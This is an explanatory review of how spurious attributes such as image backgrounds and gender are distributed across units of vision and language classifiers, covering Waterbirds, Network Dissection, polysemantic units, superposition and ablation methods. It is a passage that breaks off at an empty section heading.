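# How widely spurious attributes are spread across the units of vision and language classifiers

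## What is a spurious attribute, and what does it mean for a unit to encode it?

A spurious attribute is a property of an input that predicts the right label in a classifier's training data but does not determine it. A classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, into categories. It often comes to rely on spurious attributes, such as the water behind a seabird, the surface texture of an object, or the pronouns in a biography. A core attribute, such as a bird's shape and plumage, does determine the label. Researchers have tried to locate spurious attributes inside networks and count the components that carry them. Published counts range from a handful of components to about a third of a layer, in large part because studies differ in how they measure whether a component carries an attribute.

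### Waterbirds and related datasets

The standard test case is an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly.

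The 4,795 training images fall into four groups by bird and background: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The two groups in which the background matches the label are usually called majority groups, and the other two minority groups, as in *Just Train Twice* (2021). In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

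Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on general photographs, on this data. It labelled every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test images. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and spurious attribute it handles worst (here, waterbirds on land), was 60.0%. The average barely reflects this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data. The gap persists in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), where a standard classifier gets 97.3% of landbirds on land right and 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

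However, the worst-group accuracy of a "standard" model depends heavily on the training recipe. Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from a ResNet-50 at 74.9%. Worst-group accuracy after removing units therefore means little unless the study also reports the accuracy before removal.

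CelebA is one of four other datasets that recur in this literature. It contains photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour (blond or dark), and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA that reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

ISIC is a collection of images of benign and malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that an ordinary network learns to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Accuracy matters most on malignant lesions with a patch, but nobody can measure it without making such images, because the dataset has none.

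The Bias in Bios dataset contains 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. The classifier predicts the occupation, and gender is the spurious attribute. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how much more often a classifier correctly identified women than men in each occupation. Across occupations, this gap correlated with the existing gender balance at 0.82 to 0.86. After they deleted first names and gendered pronouns, the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74. Gender is thus spread over many words of the input, which is a separate matter from how a network spreads it over units.

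CivilComments is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and many researchers use the version in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). The spurious attribute is the mention of any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Combining the eight identities with the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.1% average and 55.6% worst-group accuracy for an ordinary model. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, the group with the lowest accuracy, at 44.0%, is non-toxic comments that mention Black identity.

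### Layers and units

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new set. A unit is one element of a layer whose value, called its activation, an experimenter can read or set. In a fully connected layer or a transformer (the design behind current language models), a unit is a neuron. In a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, a unit is a channel, which is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image to produce a grid of activations.

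ResNet-50 averages each grid in its last convolutional layer down to one number. The resulting 2,048 numbers form the penultimate layer, and from them the final linear layer computes a score for each class:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its weight for that class, and b is a constant. The image affects the decision only through these units, and each unit's direct contribution is wᵢhᵢ. A unit in an earlier layer acts through the layers after it, so no single weight describes its effect.

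### Three meanings of "encode"

"This unit encodes the background" can mean that the unit responds to the background, so its activation changes when the water behind a bird is replaced with forest. It can mean that an observer can predict the background from the activation, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on activations. Or it can mean that the classifier's output depends on the unit's information about the background, so altering that information alters the decision.

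Two units can encode a spurious attribute equally well but have different effects on the classifier's output. For example, a made-up network has three units in its penultimate layer. Units A and C are both 1 on land and 0 on water, while unit B is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The final layer's weights are 0 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C, and its constant is −0.5. A positive score means "waterbird".

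| Group | Training images | A | B | C | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | landbird |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | landbird (wrong) |

With the same group sizes as Waterbirds, this network classifies 98.8% of the training images correctly but misclassifies every waterbird on land. Units A and C have identical activations. Both respond to the background and predict it perfectly, so any ranking based on response or prediction places them equally. But A has no effect on the output, while C causes every error. Setting C to zero makes the network classify all four groups correctly.

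Unit B detects birds and never responds to the background. But birds and backgrounds are correlated in the training data, so guessing "water" whenever B is on and "land" whenever it is off is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On test images with evenly split backgrounds, the same guess is right half the time. A probe trained on the raw training set would therefore count B as a background unit. Studies that balance the groups first will report fewer background units, even if the network is the same.

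Even the successful removal of C depends on the value that replaces it. Some experimenters replace a unit's value with its mean rather than with zero. The training mean of C is 0.74, and fixing C at that value makes the network classify every bird as a landbird.

In real networks, too, an observer may be able to predict an attribute that the output does not use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-20, on pictures made of two halves, with an easy digit on top as the spurious attribute and a harder image below as the core attribute. When the two agreed in every training picture, the network scored 0% on its worst group. But a new linear classifier on the network's last features recovered the core attribute with high worst-group accuracy when the lower half was a digit or an item of clothing. It did less well when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck.

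*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides claims about a feature more finely, into six levels. A claim meets the lowest level if some decoder does better with the activations than without them, and the fifth if intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route. Meeting one level does not by itself establish the others. A count of units that predict gender therefore measures something different from a count of units whose removal changes the occupation label, even in the same layer.

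### Polysemantic units and superposition

Unlike the units in the table, many real units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) includes the word "unrelated" in its definition of polysemantic units to separate them from "multifaceted" ones, which respond to many types of feature that may belong together. Looser definitions give high counts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a neuron is polysemantic if it ranks among the top 30% by activation for more than one class, and in the language model GPT-2 the top neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. Two random selections of 30% would already overlap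 by 30%, and both classes consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds to talk about films would count as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that counts are also inflated by neurons that respond to a shared word form rather than to different concepts. For inputs containing words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form, as "river bank" and "savings bank" do.

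A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. A direction is a particular mixture of activations, such as "unit 1 up and unit 2 down by the same amount". Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic units, but neither polysemantic units nor a widely spread attribute proves it.

Spreading is easy to get without it. A hundred units could all be copies of one water detector. Polysemantic units can also arise without it, as Shi and colleagues show by rotating two features through 45° in a layer of two units. Applied to birds, the rotation gives

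unit 1 = (bird + background)/√2
unit 2 = (bird − background)/√2

Both units now respond to both attributes, but no information is lost, because there are only two features for two units and their directions are at right angles. A final layer that weights the two units equally recovers the bird and cancels the background exactly. If we delete unit 1 because it responds to the background, the same weights give (bird − background)/2, so a classifier whose output did not depend on the background now depends on it.

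Training can produce such mixing even when a layer has enough units to represent each feature separately. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which the random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a pressure towards sparse activations then preserves the arrangement. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of these collisions is expected mathematically, even when neurons outnumber features. The evidence comes mainly from simplified models, but it is enough to show that a polysemantic unit does not necessarily mean its layer has too few units.

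The mechanism of superposition itself is clearest in a toy network by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With two features, one hidden unit, W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the hidden unit's value is h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, h is positive, so the first output recovers that feature, while the second output receives −h, which ReLU sets to zero. If only the second is present, the reverse happens. If both are present at equal strength, h is zero and neither is recovered.

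The scheme therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. For two independent on-off features, each present with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate that this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That is 95% when p is 0.05 and nothing when p is 0.5. The best linear decoder recovers half at any p, so a mediocre score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing. Elhage and colleagues studied a larger version with five features and two hidden dimensions. They found that when every feature was present on every input, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

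On this account, an image background is a poor candidate for superposition because every photograph has one. Mentions of a particular religion in online comments are rarer and would be better candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* says more generally that rare features are natural candidates, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Applying this to backgrounds and religion is an inference from a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

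A network can also encode an attribute along a clean direction that doesn't match any single unit. Elhage and colleagues expect features to line up with units only where the network applies a function such as ReLU to each unit separately, as in convolutional layers and in the neurons inside a transformer's layers. Even there, they often don't. A transformer applies no such function to the running vector it passes from layer to layer, so a count of that vector's "units" depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

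### Why the number of units matters

Suppose an engineer finds that ten of the 2,048 units in a penultimate layer carry the background, that the output depends on them, and that they carry almost no information about the bird. Fixing those ten at a suitable constant stops the background from affecting the decision and keeps the bird information. If instead 700 units carry the background and most of them also respond to plumage, removing them takes away much of the bird information too, and accuracy on waterbirds on land may fall rather than rise. The number of units alone does not distinguish these cases, since 700 copies of a unit that detects only water would be as safe to remove as ten. Ablation, which sets units to a fixed value and measures what changes, can help tell them apart. Where the two attributes share units, it is more promising to keep every unit and change its weight, as last-layer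 retraining does by refitting the final linear layer on data with balanced groups. In the rotated pair above, equal weights remove the background completely, which deleting either unit cannot do.

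## How many image units respond to backgrounds, textures and several concepts at once?

The best-known counts of what image units respond to come from general-purpose networks, not from classifiers trained on biased data such as Waterbirds. Many of these counts use the method introduced in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which compares where a unit is active in an image with where a concept appears. This method measures only response, one of the three meanings of "encode".

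### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs images with labelled regions. Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts. These include 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours, with some concepts counted in more than one category. Most labels cover an outlined region, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

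The procedure for each unit is as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of those positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above that level.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels of each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).
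5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. Otherwise leave it unlabelled.

The score adds up pixels over all the images:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

If the images contain a million pixels in total, the unit is active on 5,000 of them. Suppose water covers 20,000 pixels and 3,000 of the unit's active pixels fall on water. The two regions together then cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/22,000, or about 0.14. That is a reasonably good score. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show ten example units from ResNet-152, a deep network, with scores from 0.087 to 0.293.

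The 0.04 cut-off is far easier to reach for small or rare concepts than for large ones, because the unit always marks the same number of pixels:

| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Overlap needed for an IoU of 0.04 | Share of the unit's active pixels that must fall on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 385 pixels | 8% |
| 2% | 962 pixels | 19% |
| 10% | 4,038 pixels | 81% |
| 20% | 7,885 pixels | impossible |

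In the top row, a unit gets its label with only 8% of its active area on the concept, compared with 0.5% for a unit that fired at random. But no unit can get the label of a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, so a unit that fired only on sky could fail to count as a sky unit because sky covers too much of the images. The exact limit varies, since Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images that have labels for that kind of concept, but the method is clearly ill-suited to large backgrounds.

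*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off for labelling a unit as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other cut-offs change the number of labelled units but not the order in which networks rank. This supports comparisons between networks, but the number of units found to carry a background in any one network still depends on the cut-off.

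### Counts by kind of concept

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, gives counts for each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. The counts are based on descriptions by three raters, who looked at the image patches that activated each unit most. Raters then judged whether the description chosen for each unit was valid.

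| Kind of description | Layer 1 (96 units) | Layer 2 (256) | Layer 3 (384) | Layer 4 (384) | Layer 5 (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No valid description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |

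Colour units make up 38% of the first layer and 5% of the last. Texture units account for 9% of the last layer and scene units for 8%. Zhou and colleagues also asked raters to judge the automatic labels for units that had valid descriptions. In the last layer, the raters accepted 71% of these labels overall but only 39% of those for texture units, so automatic texture counts may be particularly unreliable.

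No row gives the number of background units. A unit that responds to the forest behind a bird could be counted under scenes, under the object "tree", or under textures or colours. Also, AlexNet's task here was to recognise places, so a forest was a core attribute.

The same problem affects later counts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 kinds of place. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These 93 matches are distinct concepts rather than units, since several units can match the same concept, as happened with "airplane" and "head". The 2017 and 2020 figures are also not directly comparable, because the later study defined each unit's active region as the top 1% of positions and took its concept labels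 from a segmentation network.

Training also affects what units respond to. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels had many texture units and few object units. One of these networks, trained to colour grey photographs, had almost no colour units. They also found that AlexNet had more texture units and fewer object units when trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training.

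Waterbirds classifiers usually start from a pretrained network, so they may inherit many of their background units from earlier training instead of learning them from the biased Waterbirds images. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object, and retrained it to recognise places. Afterwards, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer still responded to the same concept. Most of the other 117 responded to a new concept that looked similar to the old one: 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. One unit, for instance, responded to white dogs before the retraining and to waterfalls after it. Zhou and colleagues did not test a biased dataset, however.

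### How the counts move with the activation threshold

Zhou and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5%, but also tried values from 0.25% to 4% on AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They found fewer objects with a tighter threshold, while a looser one gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. For example, two units labelled "painting" and "horse" at 0.5% both became "brown" at looser thresholds.

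Part of this shift is arithmetic. A colour that covers 20% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.025 when the unit marks 0.5% of positions, but 0.2 when it marks 4%. The rest comes from how the units behave. The horse unit is most active on horses and more mildly active on brown things generally. For a horse classifier, "horse" is a core attribute and "brown" could easily be a spurious one, so changing the share of positions marked could move the same unit from one column to the other.

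A network can store the same information along directions that match no single unit, so it may not be reasonable to count units at all. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a larger version of the 45° rotation described earlier. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so concepts line up with real units much more than with random directions. But when Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Accuracy therefore hardly depends on this alignment, and nothing guarantees that a particular background will have units of its own.

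### How many units a concept needs

Giving each unit one label ignores that other units may carry the same concept and that the unit may also carry other concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, studied both kinds of overlap by training probes on combinations of units. They mainly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with images from Broden.

Fong and Vedaldi trained one set of probes to outline a concept in an image and another to predict whether the image contained it. Each probe in the second set computes a weighted sum of the units' average activations and turns it into a probability. They then kept only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained a new probe on those. They repeated this with different numbers of units to see where performance stopped improving.

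| Task | Kind of concept | Units at which average performance peaked or levelled off, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | Materials and object parts | 8 |
| Outline the concept | Objects | 16 |
| Outline the concept | Colours | 128 |
| Detect it in the image | Scenes | about 15 |
| Detect it in the image | Most other kinds | up to 50 |

On average, combinations of units did better than the best single unit on both tasks, and up to four times as well for some colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the figure of 16 units for objects for a baseline.

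Scenes are the closest category in this table to backgrounds, and 15 units is only 6% of the layer. However, this is the number of units that a probe can usefully combine, which may differ from the number that represent the scene. The count could be too low, because duplicate units may add nothing to a probe, or too high, because a probe for "kitchen" can succeed by using units that respond to ovens.

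Fong and Vedaldi also conclude that a unit often helps to encode several concepts. Broden has outlines for 682 concepts. If each concept used eight of the 256 units, each unit would help to encode about 21 concepts on average. This is a rough estimate, because eight is the average for the kinds of concept that need the fewest units, and AlexNet may not represent all 682 concepts well.

### Units described by logical formulas

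A unit that responds to several concepts may still have a sensible description if the concepts are related. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection by describing each unit with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. ResNet-18 is a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50. Their search for formulas starts with single concepts, adds one more at each step, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU.

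One unit had the Network Dissection label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of length three had an IoU of 0.12, and one of length ten reached 0.17. The longer formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Another unit's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which is a narrower attribute than "water".

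Over all units, mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this gain is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a shorter one. Even at 0.099, the marked pixels and the formula's pixels overlap in only about a tenth of the area they jointly cover.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images showed that the unit responds to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. Someone judging by the words alone would have called 68 of the 128 units (53%) polysemantic, so such a count depends heavily on which concepts the dataset labels.

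Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a text network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the image network, the better a formula described a unit, the more accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of 0.31). In the text network, the correlation was −0.60. The text units that were easiest to describe often responded to shallow cues, such as how many words the two sentences shared. An easily described unit can therefore be a warning sign when the available descriptions consist mostly of spurious attributes.

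These formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead group a unit's activations into ranges and look for a formula for each range. This suits a unit that responds strongly to horses and weakly to brown. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) continues this work and tests explanations with other labelled image collections, including one with 459 labels.

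### Scoring and splitting polysemantic units

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats polysemantic units as common, but it is harder to measure how polysemantic a given unit is. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a score for this and applies it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

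For each unit they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They pass the patches through CLIP, a network that places images and phrases in a common space, and sort them into two to five clusters. The index has three components:

- S measures how well separated the clusters are, by comparing each patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images that the patches came from.
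- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It is the gap between the best-matching phrase and the second-best, averaged over the clusters.

Clusters can appear by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each component with 20 randomised versions. They rotate the patches' positions in CLIP's space for S, shuffle the cluster assignments for Q, and use unrelated or shuffled phrases for D. They express each score as a number of standard deviations above the random average, then convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. The index is the product of the three results, so a unit at chance level on all three gets 0.125.

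The median unit in the last of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers scored higher on the index than three quarters of the units in the third block. Gupta and Kumar take this to mean that units become more polysemantic with depth, but they compared only these two blocks. About half of the top patches for one high-scoring unit in the last block showed column-like structures, and the rest showed foliage or textured backgrounds.

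Two problems give good reason to doubt the index, however. Rotating a set of points leaves the distances between them unchanged, and S depends only on those distances, so the randomised versions should score the same as the original. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that S alone perfectly separates real units in the last block from random ones, so something other than the stated procedure must be producing that result. The second problem is that the formula for D includes no comparison between clusters, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score well.

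The ranking of units is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the rank correlation with the original ranking was only 0.42. When they changed the text encoder, the correlation between the two sets of D scores was about 0.21. The index may still help find candidates for closer study, but it has no cut-off and so gives no count of polysemantic units.

Another approach, *PURE* (2024), is based on the idea that a polysemantic unit responds to each of its concepts through a different circuit, meaning a different set of units in the layers below. The method takes the images that activate a unit most, works backwards through the network to estimate how much each lower unit contributed, and clusters the images by these contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit with its own circuit. In the paper's example, a unit that responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes splits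 into a dog unit and a maze unit.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the mixed units found in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. Unit 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boars, unit 696 to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and unit 1506 to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. If hedges were a spurious attribute in a dog classifier, a clean split of unit 696 would let an engineer suppress the hedge circuit and keep the terrier one, assuming the two concepts arrive through different circuits. *DUNE* (2026) also separates a unit's concepts by starting from its strongest activations, and notes that including more activations may reveal a wider variety of concepts.

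### Several units with the same top images

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found the reverse of polysemantic units, groups of units that all respond to the same thing, when they re-examined Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet*. Singla and Feizi had used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. For each ImageNet class, they ranked the units of the penultimate layer by their average contribution to the class score, the product wᵢhᵢ from the scoring formula. Five people then judged by majority vote whether each of the top five units showed a core or a spurious attribute.

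For the class "groom", four of the top five units had nearly the same top images and similar heat maps, but people labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of these four labels were decided by three votes to two, so one changed vote could have reversed any of them; the other was decided by four to one. For "badger", three units had exactly the same five top images, and all the labels were "core".

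These were among the three worst classes out of 1,000, but Neuhaus and colleagues found that repeated images were common in many other classes. They suggest analysing combinations of units instead. For each class, they look for the directions along which the units' contributions vary most from image to image. On the same network, this method found three separate spurious attributes for "groom": brides, ceilings with lights, and trees or bushes. For "hummingbird", it found bird feeders, which had not shown up in the top five units.

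Ranking units by average contribution can count one attribute several times and miss another. The labels "core" and "spurious" also apply to a unit only in relation to a particular class. Selecting five units for each of 1,000 classes gives 5,000 selections from only 2,048 units, so some units are selected for more than one class. Neuhaus and colleagues note that some units were labeled "core" for one class and "spurious" for another.

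### Do top-activating images represent a unit's ordinary behaviour?

Almost all of these methods rely on a unit's strongest activations. Fong and Vedaldi object that this favours cases that are easy to interpret and may not reflect the unit's average behaviour. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this objection in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 721,536 images it classified correctly.

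For one unit, 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies. This makes it a monarch detector by a common standard, which requires more than 75% of the top images to match. But of the 1,241 monarchs in the full set of images, 72 did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found that even above the activation level that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images were not monarchs.

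That last figure overstates the problem, because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images. A measure that accounts for their rarity, the share of monarchs above the level minus the share of other images above it, was 0.82 out of a possible 1. The unit therefore carries a lot of information about monarchs, but it also responds to many other things that don't appear in its top 60 images.

Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None of them met the 75% standard on ImageNet photographs, and non-bus images often activated them. The two methods measure somewhat different things, since Network Dissection scores where in an image a unit activates and Gale and colleagues score whole images.

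Human judgements vary just as much with the method. Gale and colleagues showed people synthetic images, generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had a recognisable object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues had found valid descriptions for 76% of the units in the same layer, but their AlexNet was trained to recognise places instead of objects, their raters saw real image patches, and descriptions such as "red" or "striped" were allowed. Even counting only the units described as objects, their figure was 45%.

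The objection is especially important for spurious attributes because units contribute to a class score whenever they are active, not just when their activation is in its top 0.5%. A background that slightly raises the activation of 100 units can shift the score as much as one that strongly activates a single unit, and a method based only on peak activations could miss all 100.

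## What is shown by keeping or removing the top-ranked units?

Researchers use two tests to find out whether an attribute is concentrated in a few units or spread weakly over many. Both start by ranking units by how strongly they seem to carry the attribute. In a keep test, researchers read only the top k units to check whether those units are sufficient. In a remove test, they disable the top k to check whether those units were necessary. The two tests can give very different unit counts for the same network.

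### A worked example with 100 weak units

Suppose 100 units all carry the background equally weakly. Each unit's activation is on average 0.3 above its midpoint when the background is water and 0.3 below when it is land. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each unit independently, and half of the images show water. The best way to read k of these units is to add up their distances from the midpoint and guess "water" if the total is positive. The signal in this total grows in proportion to k, but the noise grows only with √k, so

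probability of a correct guess = Φ(0.3k/√k) = Φ(0.3√k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Units read | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy if each pair's noise has a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 83% | 75% |
| 30 | 95% | 80% |
| 70 | 99.4% | 81% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 82% |

With independent noise, keeping 30 of the 100 units is enough for 95% accuracy. But removing any 30 leaves 70, which still give 99.4%, and accuracy falls to 95% only when 70 are removed. A keep test that finds 30 units sufficient therefore does not show that the attribute is confined to those 30.

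If only 30 units carried the background, keeping them would give the same 95%, but removing them would leave 50%, which is chance. The two networks therefore differ only on the remove test. That test is also misleading by itself, because someone who removed 30 of the 100 units and saw almost no change might conclude that those 30 did not carry the background.

The last column of the table shows what happens when units share some of their noise, as they might if a photograph's brightness affected many of them. The formula becomes Φ(0.3√(k/(1 + 0.1(k − 1)))), which can never exceed 83% however many units there are. The accuracy with ten units is within seven points of the accuracy with all 100, so the attribute looks concentrated even though every unit carries it equally. Fong and Vedaldi measured the number of units at which a probe's accuracy levels off, and that number depends on both how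 correlated the units are and how many carry the concept.

### What value replaces a removed unit?

A disabled unit still has to pass some value to the next layer. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. The main alternatives are the unit's mean activation and, in "resample" ablation, its activation on a different input.

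Whether the removed units are fixed at their mean or set to zero can greatly change the result. Suppose the 100 units in the example each have a midpoint of 1, and the final layer outputs "water" when their total exceeds 100. Fixing 30 units at their mean leaves accuracy at 99.4%. Setting them to zero lowers the total by 30 on every image, so the network correctly classifies only 14% of water backgrounds but still nearly all land backgrounds, and accuracy falls to 57%. The other 70 units carry as much information as before, but the final layer's threshold is now too high for the reduced total.

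According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zero ablation removes both a component's mean and its variation around the mean, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component with the constant that gives the network the lowest loss, and show that no other replacement that ignores the input does less damage. They attribute any extra damage under other methods to "spoofing", in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers instead of just removing information. Spoofing accounts for almost all of the fall to 57%.

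Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, however. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting channels to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This may be because a channel is often exactly zero after a ReLU but may rarely take its mean value.

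The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when the units' mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on seven language models. In the five models with means very close to zero, the accuracy drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Image classifiers such as ResNet-50 are more like GPT-2 in this respect, because their penultimate units come after a ReLU and so have a positive mean unless they never activate.

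### Is the classifier refitted afterwards?

In the example, refitting the final layer's threshold after zero ablation would raise accuracy from 57% to 99.4%. Accuracy with the final layer fixed shows how much the trained classifier relies on the removed units, while accuracy after refitting shows how much information the remaining units hold. Both results are useful for spurious attributes, because if a refitted layer can still detect the background, later training could make the classifier use it again.

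Retraining the whole network after removing weights is a different test, because the remaining weights can learn to compensate. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, did this with individual weights, which they call neurons, on two image datasets. When they deleted the largest 10% of weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Nearly all of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. When they deleted other parts of the top 10%, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy. Far fewer weights therefore seem necessary if the network is retrained.

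### Comparison with random units

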